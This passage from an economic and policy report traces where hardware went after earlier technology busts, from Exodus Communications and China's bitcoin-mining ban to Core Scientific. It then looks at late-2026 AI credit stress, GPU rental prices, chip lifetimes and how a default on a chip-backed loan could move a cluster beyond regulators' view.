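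Chips also lose value quickly, which makes a long review more costly. If rents fell as fast as Nvidia H100 rents did up to October 2025, a cluster whose sale took 14 months, as Global Crossing's did, would lose about 40% of its rental value before the new owner took over. Lenders would press for a quick sale, and officials would have less time to negotiate conditions. Those conditions would also have to stop the new owner from moving the chips abroad, which was not a danger with buried cable.

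Even a fast and thorough review needs a law that requires the buyer to ask for permission. CFIUS might examine a foreign purchase of a US company that owns GPUs, but it has no role when one American company buys a cluster from another. Global Crossing held FCC licenses, so any buyer, American or foreign, needed government approval, and the FCC could still revoke the licenses after the sale. Running a GPU cluster in the United States requires no comparable federal license, so officials would have no license to withhold from a domestic buyer or revoke later.

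## Web-hosting centers after 2001 and cryptocurrency miners after 2021

Unlike buried fiber, computers can be shipped abroad. Two earlier busts in computing give some evidence of where the machines go and what happens to the buildings. The first hit web-hosting companies after 2001. The second hit cryptocurrency miners, through a Chinese ban in 2021 and then a crash in 2022.

### Exodus Communications

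Exodus Communications, a Californian company, ran data centers for other companies' websites. Many customers installed their own servers there and paid for space, power and an internet connection, an arrangement called colocation. During the dot-com boom, Exodus bought a rival, GlobalCenter, for $6.5 billion in shares, according to InternetNews' *The Fall Of Exodus*. Exodus's chairman later conceded that the company had expanded ahead of demand in some areas.

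Exodus filed for bankruptcy on September 26, 2001, with more than $3 billion in debt, according to eWeek's *Exodus Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Protection* (2001). At the time, it operated 44 hosting centers and was halting construction on 10 more, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Business & Finance*.

Two months later the British telecom company Cable & Wireless agreed to buy most of the business. *Cable & Wireless To Acquire Exodus* (Carolan, 2001) put the price at $575 million in cash and about $180 million in assumed debt, for assets that included 30 data centers. The *Asset Purchase Agreement* (Exodus Communications, 2001) lists GlobalCenter among the sellers, so Cable & Wireless got most of both companies for about 12% of what Exodus had paid for GlobalCenter, though Exodus had paid in its own overvalued shares.

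The new owner had also bought too early. By November 2002 it was closing half of the Exodus centers, according to Netcraft's *SAVVIS Top Bidder for C&W Assets*. In December 2003 it put its US business into bankruptcy to sell it. Converge Digest's *SAVVIS to Acquire Cable & Wireless America* (2004) reported that Savvis, an American hosting company, won a two-day auction against six other bidders in January 2004.

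| Date | Transaction | Price |
|---|---|---|
| During the boom | Exodus buys GlobalCenter | $6.5 billion in shares |
| November 2001 | Cable & Wireless agrees to buy most of Exodus | $575 million in cash, about $180 million in debt |
| January 2004 | Savvis wins Cable & Wireless's US hosting and network business | $155 million in cash, $12.4 million in liabilities |
| 2004 | Savvis sells five of the data centers and leases them back | $52 million |

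The 2001 and 2004 prices cover slightly different assets, because Cable & Wireless had also bought another hosting company, Digital Island. Light Reading's *C&W Sells US Albatross* put Cable & Wireless's total spending on US hosting at more than $1 billion. On that basis, Savvis paid less than 17 cents on the dollar, and it also got an internet network.

In the announcement that Cable & Wireless (2004) published, Savvis listed what it had acquired: the network, long-term leases on 15 data centers, a consulting business, more than 3,000 customers and the staff. It did not mention servers. The customers were the most durable part of the business. Exodus had about 3,200 customers when Cable & Wireless took over, including 15 of the 25 largest web properties, according to Telecompaper's *Cable & Wireless completes acquisition of Exodus*. The buildings also kept some value. DuPont Fabros, a property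 company, bought the five data centers and leased them back to Savvis for 15 years, as Global Custodian reported. That sale raised a third of the cash that Savvis had paid for the whole acquisition.

Equipment in closed buildings was worth very little. In its *Notice of Motion* (2003), the bankrupt Cable & Wireless USA asked a court to let it sell the equipment "idle and collecting dust" at a hosting center in Sunnyvale, California, and a network site in Orlando, Florida. The buyer offered $1.1 million for all of it, more than the appraisers' estimate but only about five months' rent on the two sites. The inventory includes wire cages, server racks, power distribution units and generators, which last much longer than servers. But the company told the court that moving them for use elsewhere would cost too much.

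The Exodus sales don't provide a price for used servers, because many of the machines belonged to customers. Computers make up much more of the cost of an AI data center than of a web-hosting center, and a GPU server is valuable enough to be worth moving. Lenders to an AI data center can therefore sell the site as a working business or sell the chips and leave the building empty, a choice Exodus's creditors mostly lacked.

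Besides Savvis, the 2004 bidders that Netcraft named were the investment firm Gores and five investment vehicles, one of which DuPont Fabros had formed. After an AI bust, a regulator used to dealing with a few technology companies might likewise find that a cluster's new owner was a fund with no experience of AI rules.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In Bitcoin mining, computers race to solve a numerical puzzle by guessing, and whoever finds an answer earns new coins. The number of guesses per second is the hashrate. Miners use chips that can perform only this calculation, so nobody can train an AI model on them. Mining machines are still a useful test of how portable computing hardware can be, because each one works alone and needs only electricity and an internet connection.

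The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, publishes estimates of where mining takes place. China had 75.5% of the world's hashrate in September 2019, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share was already falling sharply when the government cracked down in June 2021. The global hashrate then dropped by 38% within the month.

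Other countries' shares grew quickly. Between the end of April and August 2021, the US share rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. By December 21 the global hashrate had almost returned to its level before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). But China had reappeared in the data in September, with 22.3% of the total after two months at zero.

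Dividing a country's reported hashrate by its share gives the size of the whole network, which can be used to check how much mining had really moved. The figures below, in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second, combine Cambridge's numbers with China's June share from CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022).

| Month in 2021 | Whole network | Reported in China | Reported elsewhere |
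|---|---|---|---|
| June | 120 | 41 | 79 |
| August | 121 | 0 | 121 |
| September | 137 | 30 | 106 |

Taken literally, the table means that miners abroad replaced the whole Chinese industry within two months, and that three-quarters of it then came back in one month. The Cambridge researchers thought such a fast return was unlikely, because it takes time to find or build hidden sites on that scale. They explained the figures by suggesting that many miners had stayed in China and disguised their location.

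The estimates depend on miners' internet addresses. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and divide the rewards. A few pools give Cambridge a breakdown of their members' addresses by country. The sample covers only about a third of the global hashrate, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*. A miner who connects through a foreign server appears to be in that server's country. In August 2021, Germany and Ireland together had 9.2% of the reported total, or about 11 exahashes per second, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country.

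The September figures support this explanation. The hashrate reported outside China fell by about 15 exahashes per second that month, while the whole network grew by 16. Miners abroad had little reason to switch off in a growing market, so roughly half of China's apparent recovery probably came from correcting false locations. A change in the sample of pools could account for some of it. If all 30 exahashes per second of the apparent recovery had been running in China throughout the summer, only about a quarter of June's Chinese hashrate would have left the country or shut down by September.

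Some machines certainly moved abroad within months, but Cambridge's data don't show how many because they don't identify individual machines. A rise in American hashrate may come from machines moved from China or from new ones.

Miners normally have a good reason to use a nearby server, because a slow connection can lose them rewards. The Cambridge researchers therefore trusted their map except after a shock, such as a ban, that gives miners a reason to hide. A regulator who located AI chips by their users' internet addresses would likewise have the least reliable data just after a new rule took effect.

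AI chips would be harder to track than mining machines in one respect, because AI training leaves no public record like bitcoin's record of transactions. Anyone can estimate bitcoin's total hashrate from that record, so observers knew within days that a large part of the network had stopped mining. On the other hand, the covert miners used small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid, and a large training cluster is much harder to split up this way.

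China's ban has never fully worked. By October 2025 the country was back in third place with 14% of global mining, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, which attributes the return to cheap electricity and a data-center boom in some provinces. After repeated power cuts, Kazakhstan raised taxes on its new mining industry and began to pursue unregistered miners, and its share of global mining fell to 13.2% by January 2022.

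A ban forced China's miners to move while mining was highly profitable, so they had a strong reason to find new sites quickly. In an AI glut, low rents would make it less worthwhile to ship GPUs abroad and set them up again. The exception would be countries that cannot buy the chips legally, where buyers already pay extra for smuggled ones.

### The used graphics cards of 2022

Cryptocurrency prices fell heavily in 2022. On September 15 of that year, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced mining with a system in which people who pledge coins as a deposit take turns confirming transactions. Miners had produced Ethereum's currency largely on GPUs made for video games. No other coin that people could mine on those cards was big enough to keep them all in use, so owners sold large numbers of them second-hand, and card prices fell.

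This glut did little for anyone who wanted to train a large AI model. In mining, each card works alone and reports only its results, so miners often connected cards through cheap links that carried at most about one gigabyte a second. GPUs that train a model together must repeatedly exchange the changes each has calculated. For a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, that can mean 14 gigabytes per exchange:

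14 GB ÷ 1 GB per second = 14 seconds

14 GB ÷ 300 GB per second ≈ 0.05 seconds

The second speed is typical of the links between data-center GPUs in one server. Over 100,000 exchanges, the slow link would add 16 days of waiting and the fast one a little over an hour. Better connections between gaming cards would shorten the wait, and some training methods exchange far less data, but the cards also have much less memory than data-center GPUs. Buyers could use the cards to run small models or adapt existing ones.

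Unlike the 2022 glut, the surplus in an AI bust would consist mainly of data-center GPUs, many of them already in servers with fast links and enough memory for serious training. The 2022 glut shows that thousands of owners can sell GPUs at once without any regulator knowing who buys them. But buyers after an AI bust could do more with their chips, so the 2022 glut understates the risk.

### Core Scientific

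Core Scientific, one of the largest American bitcoin miners, filed for bankruptcy in late 2022. It had borrowed $38.6 million from the lender NYDIG against 27,403 of its machines, about 18% of the 153,000 it was running for itself, according to CoinDesk's *Core Scientific to Hand Crypto Mining Rigs to NYDIG* (2023). In February 2023 it agreed to give NYDIG those machines to cancel the debt. Bloomberg's *Bankrupt Crypto Firm Sends 27,403 Mining Machines to Lender NYDIG* (2023) reported that they were worth about $25 million by then. NYDIG therefore recovered about 65% of the loan, or roughly $900 a machine, before moving costs.

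Core Scientific told the court that these were older models it no longer needed. It was also considering selling some of its facilities, which would leave less room for machines, according to The Block's *Core Scientific cuts deal with lender NYDIG*. The lender had the machines but needed either a site with cheap power to run them or a buyer with such a site. A lender that repossessed GPUs without their data center would have the same problem.

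The company kept its most valuable assets. It left bankruptcy in January 2024 with data centers in five states and 724 megawatts of power, according to its lawyers, Weil (2024). It then began leasing space to CoreWeave, a neocloud that had also started as a cryptocurrency miner, in its case of Ethereum. CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific in 2025, but the deal had failed by November, according to Structure Research's *Core Scientific reports 3Q25 results* (2025).

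The conversion took years. Core Scientific's results for the first quarter of 2026 show that it was charging AI customers for 243 megawatts (Core Scientific, 2026). *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by the third quarter it was charging for 485 megawatts, at a rate of more than $700 million a year. Colocation then provided 92% of revenue, up from 18% a year earlier, and the company expected to stop mining by the end of the year.

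Other miners have made the same change. Hut 8 has AI contracts worth $26.6 billion, and TeraWulf has signed multibillion-dollar agreements, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). Mining machines are useless for AI, but an AI company that uses a mining site with a large grid connection doesn't have to wait for a new connection. The mining bust of 2022 thus left behind some of the capacity for the present AI boom.

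Core Scientific's new business is also risky, because CoreWeave rents all the capacity the company currently bills for, and Core Scientific has about $4.3 billion in long-term debt. Its next large tenant, the chip designer AMD, has leased 530 megawatts, but those leases don't start until 2027. If CoreWeave stopped paying, the buildings and grid connections would remain, but the chips could be moved elsewhere. Core Scientific rents out only space and power, so the chips belong to the tenant or to someone who financed the tenant. A register of data centers would still list the site, but it wouldn't show that the chips had gone unless they were recorded separately.

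## The AI build-out at the end of 2026

Shares in CoreWeave, the neocloud whose rent supports Core Scientific, fell by more than 15% on October 14, 2026, during a worldwide sell-off of technology shares, and its bonds fell too. Investors and lenders were losing confidence in the build-out even though customers were paying close to the year's highest rents for Nvidia's newer GPUs.

### CoreWeave's debt

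Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) put CoreWeave's debt at around $50 billion, almost four times the revenue of nearly $13 billion that analysts expected for the year. They also expected a loss of $2.13 billion. CoreWeave planned to spend between $35 billion and $39 billion on new capacity in 2026, so it had to keep borrowing. The bonds it had issued in April fell in price until their yield, the annual return a new buyer would earn if CoreWeave paid in full, rose above 16%.

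Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 10% of the insured debt each year. Reuters reported that this price implied a chance of nearly 63% that the company would default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. The implied chance depends on how much creditors would lose in a default. If they would lose half their money, a premium of 10% a year corresponds to a default risk of about 20% a year, and over five years:

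1 − e^(−5 × 0.10 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 63%

If creditors lost 80% in a default, perhaps because used GPUs had become hard to sell, the same premium would imply only about a 46% chance of default. Sellers of this insurance also charge extra for bearing the risk, so both figures probably overstate how likely they think a default is.

Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave pays about 7% interest on 96% of its debt, because most of the customers who have signed for the capacity have top credit ratings. Even at that rate, interest takes about $3.4 billion a year, or a quarter of expected revenue. Buyers of the company's ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16%, so every $1 billion of new borrowing would cost at least $80 million a year more than it would at 7%. High yields therefore threaten CoreWeave's expansion first. They would threaten its survival if it had to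 replace old loans at the new rates, or if a large customer stopped paying.

### Banks reduce their exposure

By November the caution had spread to deals with much stronger backing. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported on November 9 that some banks were reluctant to finance new projects even with guarantees from companies such as Anthropic and Google. A few weeks earlier, banks had been eager to finance AI deals. Since then, the Democrats had won control of Congress, which raised the prospect of stricter oversight of data centers, and the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen 6.4% in a day. *中期选举后“黑天鹅”真要飞？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, reported that the newly elected governor of Texas, where many developers are building, had called for an immediate halt to construction.

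Several banks tried to sell loans they had made. The Dutch bank ING invited bids for more than ten data-center loans worth about $500 million, which 财联社 described as one of the first auctions of its kind. The package included a $25 million share of a loan for a New Mexico campus of Stargate, the data-center project of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Oracle had sent that site's developer a notice invoking force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company from its obligations after events outside its control. The total on offer, including loans from the French bank Société Générale, was as much as $800 million, according to Sing Tao Daily's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026). The Financial Times found that lenders were selling debt tied to chips as well as data centers, according to Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026).

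HSBC did find a buyer for $300 million of Stargate loans, at about 85% of face value (Alves, 2026, *Bancos começam a vender créditos ligados a centros de dados de IA*), so it lost about $45 million. If such a loan paid 7% interest and had five years to run, a buyer at that price would earn about 11% a year. That return suggests the buyer was worried about the borrower, but much less than CoreWeave's bondholders were.

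These sales are small compared with the sums the industry wants to borrow. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026, according to Reuters. Some banks that shed risk still want to lend. JPMorgan and Citigroup sought investors to take on part of the possible losses on AI loans that the banks would keep, which frees the banks to lend more, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026). A neocloud could also still borrow in the autumn if it had collateral. Reuters reported that Nebius gave up a plan to issue high-yield bonds in October but arranged a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup, secured by its assets, the same month.

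Nvidia supports much of this borrowing. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from the Chinese site 中财网, reports that Nvidia has promised its cloud customers up to $118 billion in guarantees. Reuters describes a typical deal in which a chipmaker guarantees the debt that pays for the chips and the rent on the data center that houses them. The customer can then borrow on the strength of the chipmaker's credit.

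Lucent's customer financing served the same purpose, although Lucent lent its own money, while Nvidia has to pay only if a customer fails. Customers are most likely to fail when demand for compute is weak and Nvidia is also losing orders.

### A year of rising rents

GPU rents rose in 2026, although many people in late 2025 had expected them to collapse. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* pointed out at the time that the rent of an H100 on Amazon's cloud had fallen by as much as 88% since January 2024. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a search for 64 H100s or H200s in spring 2026, in which half the providers asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

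The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory, and the B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. Ornn, which builds its price index from completed rentals, put the price of renting a B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 six weeks later. By early December the price was $8.92.

Indexes differ on how much chip rents rose. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, compares two of them over the three months to early December. Ornn's B200 price rose by 40%, from $6.38 to $8.92, while SemiAnalysis's rose by 20%, from $5.52 to $6.62. The gap may come from different mixes of contracts, because customers who need a chip today usually pay more than those who commit for a year. A regulator using rents as a warning sign would have to choose an index, though both rose.

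Meanwhile, the price of AI services fell. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Anthropic's average price per million tokens dropped from $1.46 in late August to $0.75 in late November, according to 财联社's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (2026). Over the same period, Ornn's B200 rent rose by 48%. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concludes that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge. That depends on how many tokens each chip produces. To keep the same ratio of revenue to rent, a company paying these prices would have needed this increase in tokens from each GPU-hour:

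1.48 ÷ (0.75 ÷ 1.46) ≈ 2.9 times

Better software and smaller models can increase output substantially, but nearly tripling it in three months would be hard. If companies fell short, their margins shrank, and companies with shrinking margins will eventually resist higher rents.

Customers' spending had also slowed. Ramp, a company that handles payments for tens of thousands of American businesses, found that spending on tokens jumped 42% in July, then grew only 1.5% in August and September combined and 1.65% in October. The largest customers slowed first. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, thinks that much office work doesn't need a smarter model, so further price cuts attract little new use. In the week to November 15, however, spending was 12% higher than a month before. Ramp's figures cover only what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude consumers, foreign customers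 and the compute that AI companies use for training, so total demand for GPUs may not have slowed.

### Did the loss of credit push rents up?

New AI debt fell steeply between June and September, and because a credit squeeze can limit supply, that fall could seem to explain the high rents of 2026. If it did, high rents would be an early symptom of a bust and only weak evidence of how much compute customers wanted.

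Lending fell too late to explain the rise in B200 rental prices, which had more than doubled between early March and mid-April, months earlier. Providers were already sold out that spring. SemiAnalysis attributed the shortage to demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to the growing use of AI in general. The banks became reluctant to finance guaranteed deals much later, in the few days before November 9, according to two of Reuters' sources.

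Data centers also take time to build. Those that opened in autumn 2026 had mostly raised their money long before, so a lender who withdrew in September could hardly have reduced the supply of compute in October. And rents fell in November, the month when they should have climbed fastest if the retreat of lenders had been driving them.

Tight credit may still have contributed to the rise in rents after August. Customers who expected few new data centers in 2027 had a reason to secure chips early, which would raise rents before any shortage began. No rent index can separate this motive from ordinary demand. But most of the year's increase occurred because customers wanted more compute than providers had. If the credit squeeze greatly affects supply, the effect should appear from 2027, when the projects that lost their financing would have opened.

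### Signs of a surplus in November

On November 24 SemiAnalysis told clients that it was starting to see "a broader pricing cooldown" in Nvidia chips, according to Parekh. The main example was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also runs his AI business and rents out much of its compute. The investment bank Nomura says SpaceX has been Nvidia's largest customer since mid-2026, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？*.

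SpaceX had charged $15 to $15.50 an hour for each Blackwell GPU in a small cluster. It cut this to $10 to $12, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid. According to 财联社, small customers had paid extra because they could not find chips elsewhere, and by late November they no longer had to.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金* (2026), SemiAnalysis did not publish its analysis, and neither company had publicly confirmed the non-renewal or the price cut by November 27.

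The lost business is small beside the rest of Anthropic's account. At the new asking price, 50,000 chips running all month would bring in:

50,000 × $5 × 730 hours ≈ $183 million

Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the contracted capacity, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026). At the new price, the H200s would therefore account for about 6% of that total.

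Anthropic may have left for reasons that have little to do with a surplus. SpaceX rented it the Colossus 1 data center for $1.25 billion a month after struggling with mismatched chips and slow connections to its other sites (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). The site has more than 220,000 GPUs of mixed types, so the rent averages almost $7.80 per GPU-hour. If the H200s cost Anthropic close to that average, it could now rent the same chips for less elsewhere. Its decision not to renew is better evidence about the price of older chips than about its total demand.

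Anthropic's share-sale prospectus shows that the fixed periods on some of its rental contracts with SpaceX end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the arrangement would not last beyond the middle of 2027. Musk disputes this and says Anthropic wants to rent far more. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. At the full rent of $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX can count on only about $9.3 billion over a 90-day notice period. Google's contract is smaller, at $920 million a month, but it runs until June 2029.

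The unsold servers that The Information reported date from the same weeks, and brokers told the publication that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet spare capacity. Subletting doesn't necessarily mean demand is weak, since SemiAnalysis also saw it in the spring, when chips were so scarce that tenants could divide up their clusters and rent out the parts. By December, though, sellers had to look for customers.

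Prices moved in both directions. The first two columns of figures below are Ornn's for November 24, as 自由時報 and 财联社 reported them. The last two cover the week to November 28 and come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip | Rent per hour, November 24 | Fall from autumn peak | Rent per hour, November 28 | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
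| H100 | – | – | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $6.53 | 16% | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $9.07 | 8.8% | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $10.87 | 24% | $10.85 | −5.7% |

Only the B300, the newest of the four chips, was still falling in price at the end of the month. EconoTimes suggests that renters may have expected more B300s to arrive soon, which would reduce the premium for having one early. Ornn's head of markets described a single small drop in the on-demand market when a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The chief executive of General Compute, a neocloud, estimated that the rule might free about one gigawatt of capacity for other customers, which he considered too little to cause an extreme glut.

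Musk offered another explanation for the mixed prices on November 28, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He said that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while tightly linked clusters were getting more expensive, in some cases significantly, so SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising. This is a seller's account of its own prices, but it fits the reported cut for small clusters.

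By Musk's account, the frontier training runs that regulators watch most closely were not getting cheaper. But 5,000 GPUs are a small deployment only by 2026 standards. If well networked, 5,000 B200s running at 40% of their top speed could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 26 days.

### Which kind of bust has happened

By December 5, 2026, the AI bust was limited to share prices, which had fallen sharply. CoreWeave's shares were down 35% in the year to November 9, and the Nasdaq 100 was in a correction, at least 10% below its peak.

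Credit had become scarce and expensive for neoclouds and independent data-center operators, and banks were scrutinizing all other borrowers more closely. But hyperscalers and some neoclouds with collateral could still borrow, and the wave of defaults that would start to move clusters to new owners had not come.

There was also no glut, because rents were still well above cost. 中财网 estimates that a cloud company recovers the cost of a B200 in about nine months. A B200 rented at $8.92 an hour with no idle time earns about $58,600 in that period. If rents halved, recovering the same sum would take 18 months, which is still within most estimates of a chip's life. However, that calculation leaves out idle time, and a heavily indebted company could fail long before rents fell by half.

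Orders for new chips also continued, which is the main reason to expect a glut later. JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. Shipments in 2027 would nearly match those of the previous two years combined. Demand for computing would have to grow enormously to absorb them at present rents, and by more than the chip counts suggest, because newer chips do more work. The head of one Goldman Sachs trading desk called oversupply the biggest medium-term risk, ahead of power or permits.

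Companies that sell AI infrastructure disagree, though they have a commercial interest in doing so. Dell's chief operating officer expects demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, and CoreWeave's chief executive says demand is still growing faster than the industry can build. SemiAnalysis, which reported the SpaceX cuts, does not think the market has peaked either. It calculates that new Blackwell projects still earn a good return, assuming Nvidia's high-end GB300 rents for about $12 an hour.

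Manufacturers could also produce more chips than data centers have room and power for, a danger that 中财网 mentions. Owners would then have idle chips in storage while rents for installed chips stayed high, so anyone tracking only rents would miss the surplus. Chips still in their boxes are also much easier to move than chips in a working cluster.

### How long an AI chip stays useful

If rents did collapse, the damage to compute-based rules would last only as long as the surplus chips were worth running. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2025) puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years. Large technology companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts, which raises the profit they report each year. A company that buys $60 billion of chips records an expense of $10 billion a year if it spreads the cost over six years, or $30 billion a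 year over two.

Kshirsagar and Chen attribute the shorter life to wear and obsolescence. An anonymous Google architect told SemiAnalysis that GPUs running at 60 to 70% of capacity last one or two years, and three at most. By Kshirsagar and Chen's figures, Nvidia's GB200 also processes users' requests four to five times as fast as the H100, which came out two years earlier, so a company using H100s pays about five times as much per token.

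The claim about wear looks too strong. At the failure rate McNulty cites, about three-quarters of chips would still work after three years, even without repairs.

Rents in 2026 are a better test of obsolescence. In late November, four years after the H100 went on sale, it rented for $2.95 an hour. That was 31% of the B200's rent, compared with the 20% that a fivefold difference in cost would suggest. An H200 rented for 72% as much as a B200. At full use, an H100 would bring in almost $26,000 a year. If it draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $1,000 a year, so no owner would switch it off for lack of income.

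This evidence rules out a one-year life for most H100s, but it can't confirm a six-year life. Nvidia kept selling the H100 for years after its launch, so many of the H100s for rent are newer than the launch date suggests. Customers also paid these rents during a shortage, and the H100's rent had more than halved in the two years before the shortage.

A bust could shorten or lengthen how long chips stay in use. If many new chips came on the market at low prices, customers would abandon the old ones first. But companies often retire working chips to free up power and space for better ones. If fewer new chips arrived, companies would have less reason to do this, and could keep an old GPU running as long as its rental income covered electricity and repairs.

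Kshirsagar and Chen conclude that surplus AI chips, unlike the surplus fiber of 2001, could not help new competitors, because the chips would wear out or become obsolete too soon. That argument is reasonable for companies that want to build a lasting business on cheap compute. It is weaker for someone who wants to train a single model, because training takes months and even a chip with two years left would be useful.

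The table below compares AI chips with the assets in the earlier busts. The entry for the chips' second owner is a forecast, because no large AI cluster has yet gone through a distressed sale.

| Asset | Useful life | Running cost | Mobility | Second owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway lines, 1840s | Decades | High, about half of revenue | None | Larger railway companies |
| Long-distance fiber, 2000s | Decades for cable, much less for the equipment that lights it | Low for dark fiber, higher once lit | None for buried cable, high for equipment | Other carriers, including state-owned ones, then investment funds |
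| Web-hosting centers, 2000s | Decades for buildings, a few years for servers | High, since rent, power and staff continue when space is empty | None for buildings, high for servers | Other hosting companies and property investors |
| Mining machines, 2020s | A few years | High, mainly electricity | High, needing only power and an internet connection | Lenders and other miners, some of them abroad |
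| AI chips, 2026 | One to three years by Kshirsagar and Chen's estimate, five or six in company accounts | Low compared with late-2026 rents | High for single servers, lower for a large cluster that needs power, cooling and fast links | Probably lenders at first, then companies with cash and powered sites |

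## A default on a chip-backed loan and who would get the cluster

In June 2025 xAI borrowed $5 billion on terms that reportedly let its lenders take over and rent out its Colossus cluster near Memphis after a default. That right ended in March 2026, when xAI's new parent company, SpaceX, repaid the debt. The loan remains useful for working out how a large cluster could pass to a new owner and how much a regulator would still know about it afterwards.

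### The Colossus loan

The debt consisted of $2 billion in loans and $3 billion in secured notes, all due in 2030 and most of it at 12.5% interest, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its share sale. Fortune (2025) reported that the money was for general corporate purposes and could help pay for Colossus. The claim that lenders could take over the cluster comes from McNulty. SpaceX's summary of the debt doesn't include it, but that is weak evidence against the claim because such summaries leave out most of a loan contract.

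SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and had replaced the loan by March. Wang and French (2026), in *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing*, report that a new bridge loan paid off five debts, three of them xAI's. The new lenders have a claim on SpaceX as a whole but no special claim on any cluster. The xAI contracts set penalties of about $247 million for early repayment. But the bridge loan's interest rate was only about 4.6% in March, so SpaceX would save almost $400 million a year in interest on the $5 billion.

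The group still has other chip-backed debt. Between October 2025 and April 2026, an xAI subsidiary signed three leases with Valor Equity Partners, SpaceX director Antonio Gracias's investment firm. The subsidiary sold GPUs to Valor and leased them back. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion*, puts the total payments, which SpaceX guarantees, at close to $20 billion. SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded that the subsidiary kept effective control of the GPUs, so it treated Valor as a lender and the GPUs as collateral.

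Valor also planned to borrow. Wirz's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* reports that it would raise up to $7.5 billion from shareholders and $12.5 billion in debt. xAI's rent would pay off the debt over five years, but some prospective lenders wanted to be repaid within three, according to Outlook Business' *xAI in Talks with Valor Equity for $12 B*.

The same GPUs can therefore have a legal owner, lenders to that owner, an operator, and a customer who decides what runs on them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that such structures often separate economic risk from operational control. A chip registry that recorded only the legal owner would miss the companies a regulator most needs to reach.

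### From default to sale

A borrower can default on a chip-backed loan without missing a scheduled payment. Suppose a neocloud borrows $60 million against GPUs worth $100 million, and the contract caps the loan at 75% of the GPUs' value. If the GPUs fall to $70 million, the cap drops to $52.5 million and the lender can demand $7.5 million immediately. If the neocloud cannot raise the money, it is in default.

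If the borrower doesn't resist, the lender can take the chips without going to court. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that US states use for secured loans, lets a lender sell or lease seized equipment if it does so in a commercially reasonable way. So a lender could rent out a repossessed cluster even if its contract didn't mention renting. It could also sell the chips privately, with no public list of buyers.

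A borrower that wants more time can file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes. The filing triggers an automatic stay, which bars creditors from seizing the company's property even if their contracts allow it. If xAI had filed, the Colossus lenders would have needed a judge's permission to take over the cluster.

Lenders in that position can argue that their collateral is losing value while they wait, and the judge can order the borrower to compensate them for the loss. Rents for H100 GPUs fell by about 3.5% a month between late 2023 and October 2025. If a $5 billion cluster lost value at the same rate, it would lose about $175 million in the first month. Few bankrupt companies have that much cash to spare, so most would have to agree to a quick sale.

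In a typical sale, the company signs a provisional agreement with one bidder, invites higher offers, and asks the judge to approve the winner, who normally gets the assets free of old debts. Secured lenders can bid what they are owed instead of cash. If the best outside offer for Colossus had been $3 billion, lenders with a claim on the whole cluster could have taken it by bidding $3.5 billion of the $5 billion xAI owed them.

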